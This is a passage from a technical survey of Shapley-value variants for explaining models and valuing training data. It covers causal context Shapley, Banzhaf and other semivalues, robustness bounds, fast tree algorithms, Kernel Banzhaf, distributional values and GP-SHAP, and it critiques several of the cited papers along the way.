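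When there are too many classes to evaluate them all, a sampling version evaluates a new class each time. Its error falls to machine precision once it has evaluated as many classes as exist, while the general-purpose estimators in the comparison still had errors after twice that many evaluations. These tests assumed that the learned graphs were correct, so they measure how accurately the methods compute the attributions, not whether the attributions are true.

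The savings disappear when Y is the output of a model that uses every feature, which is probably the most common use, because every feature is then a direct cause of Y and no subset can be reduced. Both methods help mainly when Y is a real outcome or when the model uses only some of the variables in the graph.

For a real-world outcome, the contributions explain the expected outcome for customers with these features, so they also do not add up to the actual outcome, such as whether this customer stayed. Parafita and colleagues show that if the noise in the outcome is additive and the outcome shares no hidden cause with the features, the difference between the actual and expected outcomes is the do-Shapley value of the noise.

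### When the outcome causes the features

In many prediction problems, the target is a cause of the features. A disease causes symptoms, for example, and a doctor infers the disease from them. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that existing methods fail in such anti-causal settings. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading follows

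G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrates eaten and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes.

A glucose reading of 133 nevertheless implies a 98% probability of diabetes if C is 35 and a 2% probability if C is 85, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, and learning the value of a collider makes its causes informative about each other. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, which a careless reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

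Martin and Haufe propose causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values. They observe the feature whose importance they want to measure and intervene on the others:

φ_cc(i) = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( E[ Y | X_i, do(X_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S) ] ).

Setting the glucose level by intervention cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so observing breakfast then gives no information about diabetes and C gets a value of zero. Martin and Haufe prove more generally that if the causal graph implies that a feature is independent of the target, its cc-Shapley value is zero.

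The table shows the attributions for a patient with C = 85 and G = 133, assuming a perfectly fitted model. The predicted probability of diabetes is 0.016, which is 0.134 below the average of 0.15.

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −0.133 | −0.001 | −0.134 |
| Causal Shapley | −0.236 | 0.102 | −0.134 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0 | −0.134 | −0.134 |
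| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Martin and Haufe criticise each of the earlier causal methods. In the diabetes example, the do-Shapley values are zero because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes, so the values cannot show which feature is useful for diagnosis. (Jung and colleagues require the outcome to come last in the causal order, so they did not intend their method for this case.) Causal Shapley values give breakfast a negative attribution because they explain the model's output, which both features affect. Asymmetric values handle this example well but are inconsistent elsewhere. They give X credit if X affects Y only through M, but none if Y affects X only through M, because M must then come first.

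The negative attribution for breakfast correctly explains the prediction, because the large breakfast is the reason for discounting the high glucose reading. It is wrong only if read as a statement about the disease. The cc-Shapley values explain almost none of this patient's low predicted risk. The glucose reading alone raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.28, but once breakfast is taken into account, the reading lowers it from 0.15 to 0.016, and the two changes nearly cancel.

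That gap is possible because the observed feature and the features in S play different roles in cc-Shapley values. No single function v(S) describes both roles, so the values do not come from a game and Shapley's theorem does not apply. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method gives up efficiency and the equal treatment of features, and say that this removes the misleading associations.

Scoring each feature alone is a simpler way to avoid colliders, but it misses features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with Y = X1·X2 for two independent bits and state that neither bit is informative alone. This is incorrect, because learning that one bit is 1 raises the expected value of Y from 1/4 to 1/2. The XOR of the two bits would be a correct example.

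In a second simulated example, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and the model also uses blood glucose and average blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values gave a high BMI a negative attribution, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one. In real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, two of the proteins used to predict another are each positively related to it when considered alone. Their conditional Shapley values were mixed or partly negative, while their cc-Shapley values stayed closer to these individual relationships.

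These results assume that the graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes. The method also requires a lot of computation, because each feature needs two fitted models for every subset of the other features. Martin and Haufe have not yet tested faster approximations.

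## Banzhaf values and other semivalues

Causal context Shapley values lose efficiency because no single game produces them. The Banzhaf value loses it within an ordinary game. It is the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions, with equal weight on every subset of the other features:

β(i) = [ 1/2^(d−1) ] · Σ over S not containing i of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the Banzhaf value in the 1960s to measure voting power, meaning how often one member's vote changes the result. Its supporters in machine learning claim it is simpler to interpret, less sensitive to errors in v and faster to compute than the Shapley value.

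### A coin flip for each feature

The Banzhaf value of feature i is the expected change in v when i is added to a random set of the other features, each included independently with probability 1/2. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, find this more intuitive than the Shapley value, whose weights come from orderings. They see no reason why learning that someone is a man and then that he is 40 should differ from learning the same facts in reverse. This objection is a little unfair, because the Shapley value can also be described without orderings, by drawing a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and then including each other feature independently with probability t.

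In the three-way model F with c = 6, the other two features form four subsets. Feature 1 adds 1 to three of them and 7 to the fourth, so its Banzhaf value is (1 + 1 + 1 + 7)/4 = 2.5. For general c it is 1 + c/4. The three values sum to 7.5, although the output is 9.

The formula in Möbius coefficients shows where the rest went:

β(i) = Σ over T containing i of a(T)/2^(|T|−1).

The Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value, gives each member of a pair half of the pair's joint effect. The two rules therefore agree on every game without interactions among three or more features, including G and H, where each feature gets 3. For larger interactions, the members' Banzhaf shares sum to less than the whole effect: 3/4 of a three-way term and about 2% of a ten-way term. The total can also be too large when some coefficients are negative. For example, if a vote needs two of three members to pass, each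 member has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, so the values sum to 3/2 instead of 1.

### The axiom that replaces efficiency

Karczmarz and colleagues note that the Banzhaf value satisfies a different axiom in place of efficiency:

- **2-efficiency**: if features i and j merge into one feature [ij], the attribution of [ij] in the merged game equals the sum of the attributions of i and j in the original game.

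To see why it holds, take any subset S that contains neither i nor j. Averaged over whether j is present, feature i adds

½·[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] + ½·[ v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ].

Swapping i and j gives the average for j. When we add the two averages, the terms with only one of the features cancel and leave v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S), which is what the merged feature adds to S. If we merge features 1 and 2 of F, the merged feature adds 2 or 8 with equal probability, so its Banzhaf value is 5, the sum of the two separate Banzhaf values of 2.5. Its Shapley value is also 5, but the separate Shapley values sum to 6.

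The Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies 2-efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the stricter null player axiom. In a unanimity game on t features, symmetry gives every member the same amount. Merging two members produces a unanimity game on t − 1 features, and 2-efficiency doubles the amount each member gets. After t − 1 mergers, one feature remains, which adds 1 to every subset and so gets 1. Each original member therefore gets 1/2^(t−1), and linearity extends this result to all games. The stricter null player axiom is needed to fix the scale, because doubled Banzhaf values would satisfy the other three axioms and still give zero to a feature that never changes v.

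Despite its name, 2-efficiency does not fix the sum of the feature values, because merging two features can change the values of the others. When features 1 and 2 of F are merged, feature 3 adds 1 or 7 with equal probability, and its value rises from 2.5 to 4.

### Why rescaling is a poor repair

One fix is to multiply all the Banzhaf values by the number that makes them sum to v(N) − v(∅). Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, describe this as common in practice. In F, the multiplier is 9/7.5 = 1.2, and every feature gets 3.

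But the multiplier depends on the game, so rescaling breaks linearity. Suppose we add a term 3·x1 to F. The new term alone should give 3 to feature 1 and nothing to the others, so linearity requires attributions of 6, 3 and 3. The Banzhaf values of the new model are 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which sum to 10.5 against an output of 12. After rescaling they are about 6.29, 2.86 and 2.86, so features 2 and 3 lose credit because of a term that does not involve them.

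Rescaling sometimes fails. With c = −4, every Banzhaf value in F is zero but the output is −1, so no multiplier gives the right total. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such indices for explaining models, gives an example of the opposite problem. A three-feature game is worth 0 for the empty set, for feature 1 alone and for the full set, and 1 for every other subset. The Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, but their sum should be 0, so rescaling would turn all three into zeros. The Shapley value is a better choice for anyone who needs both linearity and the right total.

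### Other semivalues

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are both semivalues. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) defines semivalues as the rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry and the stricter null player axiom. As with random-order values, positivity is also needed to exclude negative weights. The paper proves that two semivalues with the same total in every game must be identical, so the Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies efficiency.

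One can make a semivalue by choosing a probability distribution for t, the chance of including each other feature. In F, a feature adds 1 + 6t² on average, so the choice of distribution has a large effect:

| Rule | Choice of t | Each feature in F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | always 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Shapley | uniform from 0 to 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Beta(4,1) | usually small, 1/5 on average | 1.4 | 4.2 |
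| Beta(16,1) | usually very small, 1/17 on average | 1.04 | 3.12 |

The last two belong to Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley family, which draws t from a beta distribution, a two-parameter distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. They designed it for data valuation, where the players are training examples instead of features and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. Users typically rank the examples by value and discard the lowest, for instance to remove mislabeled ones. Multiplying every value by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so Kwon and Zou consider efficiency inessential here.

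These semivalues give more weight to small subsets because one more example hardly changes a model already trained on many. In a test with 200 examples, 10% of them mislabelled, correct and mislabelled examples had clearly different marginal contributions to small subsets. The difference disappeared for subsets of more than about 150 examples. The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, so it includes many contributions that are mostly noise.

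On 15 datasets with 10% of labels flipped, Beta(16,1) found the flipped labels with an average F1 score of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged.) In the extreme case, which measures each example's contribution to a training set of just one other example, the score fell to 0.442, partly because training often failed on so little data. The Shapley value did slightly better than the other methods in a test that removed the lowest-valued examples from the full dataset one by one. Kwon and Zou suggest that contributions to large subsets matter more in this test because it starts with large subsets.

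WeightedSHAP, which the same two researchers published in 2022, applies the idea to feature attribution. It computes several semivalues and selects the one that scores best on a criterion the user sets, such as how closely the top-ranked features alone reproduce the prediction. Each candidate semivalue satisfies linearity, but the resulting attributions do not, because the chosen weights depend on the model.

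### Data Banzhaf and the safety margin

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) considers a different source of noise, the random numbers used in neural network training. Training uses them, for example, to choose which examples to process together, so two runs on the same data can produce models with different accuracy. This makes both the values v(S) and the rankings of examples noisy. Wang and Jia ask which semivalue's ranking can withstand the most noise.

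Their answer uses two definitions for a training set of n examples:

- Examples i and j are **τ-distinguishable** if, for every subset size, adding i instead of j improves performance by at least τ on average.
- The **safety margin** of a semivalue is the size of the smallest error in v that can make some τ-distinguishable pair tie or change places. The size of an error is the Euclidean length of the list of errors in all 2^n values v(S).

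They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, τ·2^(n/2−1). The margin of leave-one-out is τ, and that of the Shapley value lies in between. For n = 10, the margins are 16τ for Banzhaf, 5.8τ for Shapley and τ for leave-one-out. (These figures are all too large by a factor of √2. To erase a difference of τ between two leave-one-out values, one can lower one accuracy by τ/2 and raise another by τ/2, an error of length τ/√2. The order of the rules stays the same.)

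Equal weights make the comparison of two examples most robust to error. The weights of any semivalue sum to 1, so the values of two τ-distinguishable examples differ by at least τ under every semivalue, but the error needed to cancel that difference depends on the weights. If a semivalue puts large weights on a few subsets, a small error in just those subsets is enough. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, because the comparison depends on only two accuracies. The effect of the worst error grows with the sum of the squared weights, which, for a fixed total, is smallest when all the weights are equal.

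The argument depends heavily on the definition of τ-distinguishable, which requires a difference of at least τ at every subset size. Kwon and Zou found that differences shrink as subsets grow. If the differences at small subsets are much larger than τ, a rule that favours those subsets could preserve rankings better than the Banzhaf value. With 1,000 examples, almost all of the Banzhaf value's weight falls on subsets of 450 to 550. Wang and Jia also acknowledge that their guarantee covers the worst possible error, which training noise is unlikely to produce.

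In the first experiment, the Banzhaf value nevertheless ranked images much more consistently than the Shapley value or leave-one-out. The experiment used a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and repeated the valuation five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. For the Shapley value and leave-one-out, fewer than 10% of the images in any top or bottom group were there in all five runs.

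Some of the Banzhaf value's practical advantage comes from a better way to estimate it. Wang and Jia draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. An example's estimated value is the average performance of the models trained with it, minus the average performance of those trained without it, so every model contributes to the estimate for every example. They prove that no other semivalue is a difference of two such averages, for any distribution over subsets.

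The evidence from applications is weaker. When Wang and Jia trained networks by sampling high-valued examples more often, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy or tied for it on 11 of 13 datasets, often with a lead of less than one percentage point. They report that it performs best overall at detecting mislabelled examples, but it came first on only 6 of the 13 datasets. Its average F1 score across all 13 was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the Shapley value, so a stable ranking does not guarantee good detection of wrong labels.

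### Noise points in a nearest-neighbour classifier

Zhang and colleagues studied data valuation for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training points. In an illustration with k = 5, they added training points with random labels in a corner of a two-dimensional dataset, away from the test points. The added points received Banzhaf values of zero, and the original points' Banzhaf values did not change. The original points' Shapley values fell by over 25% in total because the added points took a share.

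Suppose 30 training points are closer to a test point than the noise point is. The noise point can vote only if fewer than five of those 30 are present. The Banzhaf value includes each point by a coin flip, so the probability of this is about 0.003%. Under the Shapley value, the number of closer points that arrive before the noise point is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, so the probability is 5/31, or 16%. The Shapley value thus gives substantial weight to tiny training sets in which a distant point with a random label affects the result.

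This matters if a data market pays people according to these values, since someone could collect money by submitting junk. Zhang and colleagues describe another case where the Banzhaf value is less convincing as a payment rule. When a test point lies deep among training points of its own class, the Banzhaf values of those neighbours are close to zero because none of them is needed individually. Yet together they determine the label, and efficiency would ensure that they share the credit. This problem is more severe for leave-one-out. If every training point has an exact duplicate, all leave-one-out values are zero, while most of the Shapley and Banzhaf values that were non-zero before the duplication remain non-zero.

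Zhang and colleagues prove that computing exact Banzhaf values for nearest-neighbour classifiers is #P-hard in general. When all neighbours have equal votes, their algorithm takes time proportional to n·k² for n training points and k neighbours. It sorts the training points by distance and counts the subsets in which a given point would change the result of the vote, without listing them. For a single test point, the algorithm handled a million training points within a 10-hour limit, while computing exact Shapley values for the same game did not finish with 10,000.

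Other methods were clearly better at finding randomly flipped labels. One was the Shapley value for a different game, in which v(S) is the share of neighbours with the correct label rather than whether the vote is correct. A wrong label surrounded by correct ones lowers that share but seldom changes the vote, so the Banzhaf value for the voting game tends to miss it. Yet when Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels of the lowest-valued points, accuracy improved more if they had used the voting game to choose the points. The choice of game accounts for much of this difference, so these results provide little evidence about whether Shapley or Banzhaf weights are better.

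### Robustness of feature attributions

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) carried out a similar analysis for features. They treat the 2^d values v(S) as one vector and ask how far the attribution vector can move when v changes. The table gives the largest possible movement for d = 10 under two limits on the change in v.

| Rule | Whole vector changes by a length of 1 | Each v(S) changes by at most 1 |
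|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.0625 | 6.3 |
| Shapley | 0.447 | 6.3 |
| One fixed ordering | 1.98 | 6.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.32 | 6.3 |

The second column gives exact maxima, and the third gives upper bounds. For general d, the maxima are 1/2^(d/2−1) for Banzhaf and √(2/d) for Shapley. Lin and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest maximum among semivalues and that leave-one-out has the largest. Among random-order values, which satisfy efficiency, the Shapley value has the smallest maximum. A single fixed ordering, which asymmetric Shapley values use for a complete causal chain, has the largest.

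No efficient rule can guarantee that its attributions move less than √(2/d) when v changes by length 1. Raising v(N) by 1/√2 and lowering v(∅) by the same amount is a change of length 1, and efficiency then requires the sum of the attributions to rise by √2. The attributions move least when this increase is spread equally over the d features, and they then move by √2/√d = √(2/d). The Shapley value never moves further than this for any change of length 1.

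These norms describe random errors well. If the errors in v(S) are independent and have the same variance, the exact Banzhaf value has the least variance of any semivalue because it weights all subsets equally. That could be useful when each v(S) comes from a separate noisy measurement. When the value is estimated from a sample of subsets, however, the sampling error may matter more than the noise.

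They are less informative about systematic changes. If every v(S) can change by up to 1, raising the values of all subsets that contain feature i by 1 and lowering the rest by 1 moves feature i's attribution by 2 under any rule in the table, because the weights on its marginal contributions always sum to 1. Lin and colleagues' main theorems, which bound the effect of small changes to the input or the model, also limit the change in each v(S) separately, so they give the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and leave-one-out the same bound. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, so methods with the same bound may not be equally stable in practice.

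A rule can also have a small norm because it discards real information. Lin and colleagues point out that a rule that gave every feature zero would be perfectly robust. If d = 10 and only v(N) rises by 1, each Shapley value rises by 0.1 and each Banzhaf value by about 0.002. As with Faith-Banzhaf, equal weights make the values nearly insensitive to the output on the actual input, although a user can usually compute that output exactly.

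The method of removing features also affects robustness. Under their theorems, a small change in the input can change attributions more with conditional averaging, because it also shifts the distribution of the missing features. But these attributions are harder to manipulate by altering the model on unrealistic inputs, since conditional averaging never uses those inputs. In experiments on wine quality and handwritten digits, training networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made their Shapley attributions more stable.

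### Faster computation for trees

Equal weights simplify the calculation for decision trees. TreeSHAP can estimate v(S) by sending the input down the tree. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the input's branch. At a split on a feature outside S, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

Consider one leaf with output f. For each feature j on the path to it, let r_j be the product of the shares at the splits on j, and let m_j be 1 if the input satisfies all of those splits and 0 otherwise. The leaf's contribution to v(S) is f multiplied by m_j for each known feature and r_j for each missing one. Under coin flips, each factor averages ½·(m_j + r_j), so the leaf contributes

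f · (m_i − r_i) · Π over the other features j on the path of ½·(m_j + r_j)

to the Banzhaf value of feature i. A program can update the product with one multiplication as it moves down the tree. The Shapley weights depend on how many features are present, so a program must keep a separate number for each subset size.

Karczmarz and colleagues' algorithm computes all Banzhaf values for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D in time proportional to T·L, plus the number of features. TreeSHAP's time grows as T·L·D², which Karczmarz and colleagues reduced to T·L·D. On a dataset of 1.5 million flights with 647 features, Banzhaf values for boosted trees took 13 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the Shapley values in the SHAP package. For a single tree of depth up to 100, the times were 14 minutes and just over 5 hours.

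They also found that the two rules give similar rankings for shallow trees. They measured the average number of swaps needed to turn one rule's list of the ten most important features into the other's. For boosted trees of depth 4 to 10, the average was about one swap or fewer on three datasets and about three on the flights data. For single deep trees, it was between 1.7 and 6.8.

Karczmarz and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between Shapley and Banzhaf values on deep trees to rounding errors in the Shapley calculation. In an artificial tree with known answers, these errors overwhelmed the Shapley values at a depth of about 50, while the errors in the Banzhaf values were negligible. Two programs for computing Shapley values also disagreed on a real dataset. Some disagreement between Shapley and Banzhaf values should remain even with perfect arithmetic, because they differ in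 how they divide interactions among three or more features. A tree of depth D can contain interactions among up to D features, so the two values agree exactly on trees of depth 2 but can differ on deeper ones.

Averages over a dataset can hide such differences. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that a feature's average absolute attribution is the same for every choice of weights on the subsets if all features are binary, every combination of feature values is equally common, and each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. Real data rarely meet these conditions, but the result helps to explain why the charts of overall importance in their paper often looked identical even when explanations of individual predictions differed.

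### Estimating Banzhaf values by regression

For other models, one has to estimate the Banzhaf values from a sample of subsets. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, use the equal-weight linear regression whose solution is the Banzhaf values. They code each feature as +½ when present and −½ when absent, and fit v by least squares without a constant term. They solve the regression on a random sample that pairs every subset with its complement. One benefit of the pairing is that each feature is present in exactly half the sample, so adding a constant to v does not affect the estimates.

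They prove that the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and that the error is smaller when v is closer to a sum of separate effects. In tests on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, they allowed 20 evaluations of v per feature and measured the squared error relative to the squared size of the true values:

| Estimator | Median relative error, range over the datasets |
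|---|---|
| Kernel Banzhaf | below 0.0001 to 0.0012 |
| Separate sampling of each feature's marginal contributions | 0.0019 to 0.0173 |
| Wang and Jia's difference of averages | 0.037 to 0.055 |

Wang and Jia's estimator did worst even though it reuses every evaluation for all features. It compares subsets that contain a feature with different subsets that do not, so the effects of all the other features add noise. For a model with no interactions, this should produce a relative error of about one divided by the number of evaluations per feature, here 1/20 = 0.05, which is close to what Liu and colleagues measured. Regression estimates all the effects at once, which removes most of that noise. Sampling marginal contributions avoids it by changing one feature at a time, but each evaluation then helps to estimate only one value. This trade-off is less favorable in data valuation, where a single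 example's effect may be much smaller than the random variation between two training runs.

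## Distributional values and distributional Shapley

Data Banzhaf treats randomness in v(S) as noise that a ranking should be robust to, whereas distributional values and distributional Shapley values include randomness in their definitions. Distributional values describe how an input feature changes a random output, such as a class drawn from a classifier's probabilities. Distributional Shapley values score a training example by its average Shapley value over the datasets that might have contained it.

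### A random payoff

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and SHAP explains one of these probabilities at a time. In *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) object that this discards much of the output. They let v(S) be the random output, such as a class drawn from the probabilities the model gives when only the features in S are known.

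Write v(S, ε) for this output, where ε is the noise behind the draw, much like a program's random seed. The distributional value of feature i is the random change

ξ(i) = v(S ∪ {i}, ε) − v(S, ε),

where S is a random set of the other features and ε is independent of S. The probabilities for S can be the Shapley weights, the Banzhaf weights or those of any random-order value. The attribution is the whole probability distribution of ξ(i), not a single number.

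The Bernoulli form covers models with two possible outputs, 1 and 0. Let π(S) be the probability of a 1, draw ε uniformly between 0 and 1, and output 1 when ε ≤ π(S). Suppose that adding a feature raises π from 0.4 to 0.7. If ε is below 0.4, the output is 1 with or without the feature, and if ε is above 0.7, it is 0 either way. If ε is between 0.4 and 0.7, adding the feature changes the output from 0 to 1. This happens with probability 0.3, and the output never changes from 1 to 0.

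This result depends on using the same ε for both outputs. With a fresh seed for each, some of the changes would have nothing to do with the feature:

| Seeds | Flips upward | Flips downward | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fresh for each output | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

If π were 0.5 both with and without the feature, drawing a new random seed for each case would make a useless feature appear to change the output half the time.

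Language models raise the same problem, because they can answer the same prompt differently. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that symmetry and null player can then fail, and restores the axioms by reusing the model's stored answers. This makes the game deterministic, but the prompts with and without a given word still get separate random answers. A word that has no effect on the probabilities can therefore receive credit, which using the same random seed for both prompts would prevent.

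Averaging over S gives the distributional value. Suppose there is a second feature, and π is 0.4 with neither feature, 0.7 with only the first, 0.6 with only the second and 0.5 with both. The first feature raises π by 0.3 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.1 when it is added second. Shapley weights give each order probability 1/2, so the first feature flips the output upward with probability 0.15 and downward with probability 0.05. The ordinary Shapley value is the difference, 0.10.

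That subtraction can give a feature a Shapley value of zero even when the feature affects the output. This happens to both features in the XOR game, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its distributional value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Franceschi and colleagues define a feature's overall importance as the probability that it changes the output, which is 1 for both features here and 0.20 for the first feature in the previous example.

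### Numbers and classes

For a Gaussian output with mean μ(S) and standard deviation σ(S), the shared noise is a standard normal ε, and v(S, ε) = μ(S) + σ(S)·ε. Adding feature i to a given S changes the output by a Gaussian amount with mean μ(S ∪ {i}) − μ(S) and standard deviation |σ(S ∪ {i}) − σ(S)|. The distributional value is a mixture of these Gaussians over S. A feature that narrows the prediction from a standard deviation of 3 to 1 gets the same distribution as one that widens it from 1 to 3, so Franceschi and colleagues suggest recording the direction of the change separately.

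With three or more classes, Franceschi and colleagues add independent Gumbel noise to the model's score for each class and output the class with the highest total, which reproduces the usual softmax probabilities. Using the same noise with and without feature i gives the probability that the feature moves the prediction from class s to class r. This move is possible only if the feature raises r's score relative to s's. They derive an exact formula for these transition probabilities, so this step requires no sampling.

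They also state, incorrectly, that the choice of noise makes no difference as long as every v(S) has the right distribution. That condition does not determine the joint distribution of the outputs with and without the feature. Suppose a model is split evenly between cat and dog without a feature, and between dog and fox with it. Under Gumbel noise, the prediction changes with probability 2/3. A program could instead draw one number uniformly from 0 to 1 and output the first class if it is below 1/2 and the second otherwise. Cat would then always become dog, and dog would always become fox. The average change in each class is the same under both methods, but the transition probabilities and the overall importance depend on the sampler.

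### What becomes of the axioms

The properties that Franceschi and colleagues prove hold in different senses:

- **Average**: the mean of ξ(i) is exactly the ordinary attribution for the game of average outputs. With Shapley weights, that is the Shapley value of each class probability.
- **Null player**: if a feature never changes v, its distributional value is zero with certainty.
- **Symmetry**: with weights that depend only on subset size, interchangeable features have the same distribution.
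- **Mixing** (in place of linearity): if a model consults one submodel with probability p and another otherwise, each feature's distribution is the same mixture of its distributions for the two submodels.
- **Efficiency**: with Shapley or random-order weights, the total is correct for every ε, but only after averaging over S.

Franceschi and colleagues replace linearity because a weighted sum of two random classes is not a class. The weaker form of efficiency matters to anyone who reads the distributions one at a time. In the XOR game, the output is 0 with neither feature and with both, so the changes should sum to zero, but independent draws from the two distributions can sum to 2 or −2. Using one random ordering for all the features would give the right total in every draw, but a separate chart for each feature would not show how their changes are linked.

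Franceschi and colleagues construct the rule and derive its properties, but they do not prove a uniqueness theorem, so other rules may share those properties.

### From irises to job titles

A common way to rank features is to add up each feature's absolute Shapley values over the classes. On the Iris dataset, a standard set of flower measurements with three species, this ranking differed from the ranking by overall importance for about 80% of the training examples. In about a third of these cases, the top feature differed. The choice of ranking therefore matters, but these results don't show which one is better.

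In image classification, the method can show which parts of a picture favour one class over another. For a picture that a network labelled "Egyptian cat", the ears and tail moved the prediction away from "fox squirrel", while a paw moved it away from "plastic bag". To test this, Franceschi and colleagues blacked out parts of two images in order of each part's transition probability from one class to another. The probability of the predicted class fell while that of the alternative rose. Ordering the parts by one class's Shapley values generally changed the two probabilities more slowly or changed only one of them. Franceschi and colleagues did not try ordering by the difference between the two classes' Shapley values, which would have been a fairer comparison.

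They also measured how changing "he" to "she" affects the way the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "She works as a". The change altered the predicted job with probability 0.80, and with probability 0.46 in a larger version. The most common change in the smaller model was from pilot to nurse, with probability 0.29.

Another test used a random forest that predicted whether people had high incomes. For one person it misclassified, race had a Shapley value near zero, but its distributional value had a clearly non-zero variance, so race pushed the prediction in both directions. Across the test set, the model correctly identified 46.1% of Black high earners and 60.7% of white ones. Changing only the recorded race moved these figures to 53.8% and 57.3%, so the model used race.

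The variance was informative here because the mean was close to zero, but in general it is a poor indicator of inconsistency. A feature that always raises π by 0.3 has a variance of 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.21, which is higher than the 0.19 for the feature that flipped the output both ways, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. Reporting the two flip probabilities avoids the problem.

This detail makes the explanation much longer. For the photographs, Franceschi and colleagues kept the 25 most likely classes and merged the rest into one, which still leaves 650 possible transitions for every image patch. For now, they recommend the method only for knowledgeable users. Computing the values still requires sampling subsets, and users still have to choose how to fill in missing features.

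### Uncertainty about the model

The noise in a distributional value comes from drawing an output from a known model. In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) deal with uncertainty about the model itself. They explain the predictions of Gaussian processes, which learn a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function f. Under conditional averaging, v(S) is random because f is random, and putting it into the Shapley formula gives random attributions called stochastic Shapley values. For a Gaussian process, these are jointly Gaussian, and the paper's GP-SHAP algorithm estimates their means, variances and correlations.

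All four Shapley axioms hold for every draw of f, and Chau and colleagues prove that no other rule for random games satisfies them in this way.

GP-SHAP's stochastic Shapley values differ from distributional values in that they average over S before measuring any spread. In the XOR game nothing about the model is uncertain, so the stochastic Shapley values are exactly zero with no variance, whereas the distributional values are still +1 or −1. Franceschi and colleagues instead describe GP-SHAP as assuming independent payoffs, but all its payoffs come from the same random f and its formulas use their covariances.

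Chau and colleagues also distinguish the variance of an attribution from an attribution of variance. Take a model A·x1 + B·x2 with absent features set to 0, where A = 1 + e, B = 2 − e, and e is random with mean 0 and variance 1. When both features are present, the output is always 3, so the prediction is certain. Each feature's contribution is still uncertain, because the attributions are 1 + e and 2 − e, which each have a variance of 1.

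Attributing the variance instead requires a new game whose value is the variance of v(S). This value is 0 with no features, 1 with either feature and 0 with both, so each feature's Shapley value is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. This is also correct, because the final prediction has no variance to divide. The variance of an attribution helps us judge how far to trust it, whereas attributing the variance helps us find which features make the prediction uncertain. For means, the two calculations agree, because the average stochastic Shapley value is the Shapley value of the average game.

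In a test on California house prices, GP-SHAP gave some features much wider intervals than others. An earlier method, BayesSHAP, measures only the error from sampling subsets, and its intervals were about equally wide for every feature. More training data and more subsets generally narrowed both kinds of interval. For a model that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements, two features had attributions of similar average size for one patient, but one attribution was far more uncertain than the other.

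Uncertainty can also distort overall rankings. When Chau and colleagues ranked features by the average absolute size of their random attributions, one uncertain feature moved above another that ranked higher when they used only the mean attributions. They treat this as useful information, but an attribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 has an average absolute size of about 0.8. A feature can therefore rank highly just because the model is uncertain about its effect.

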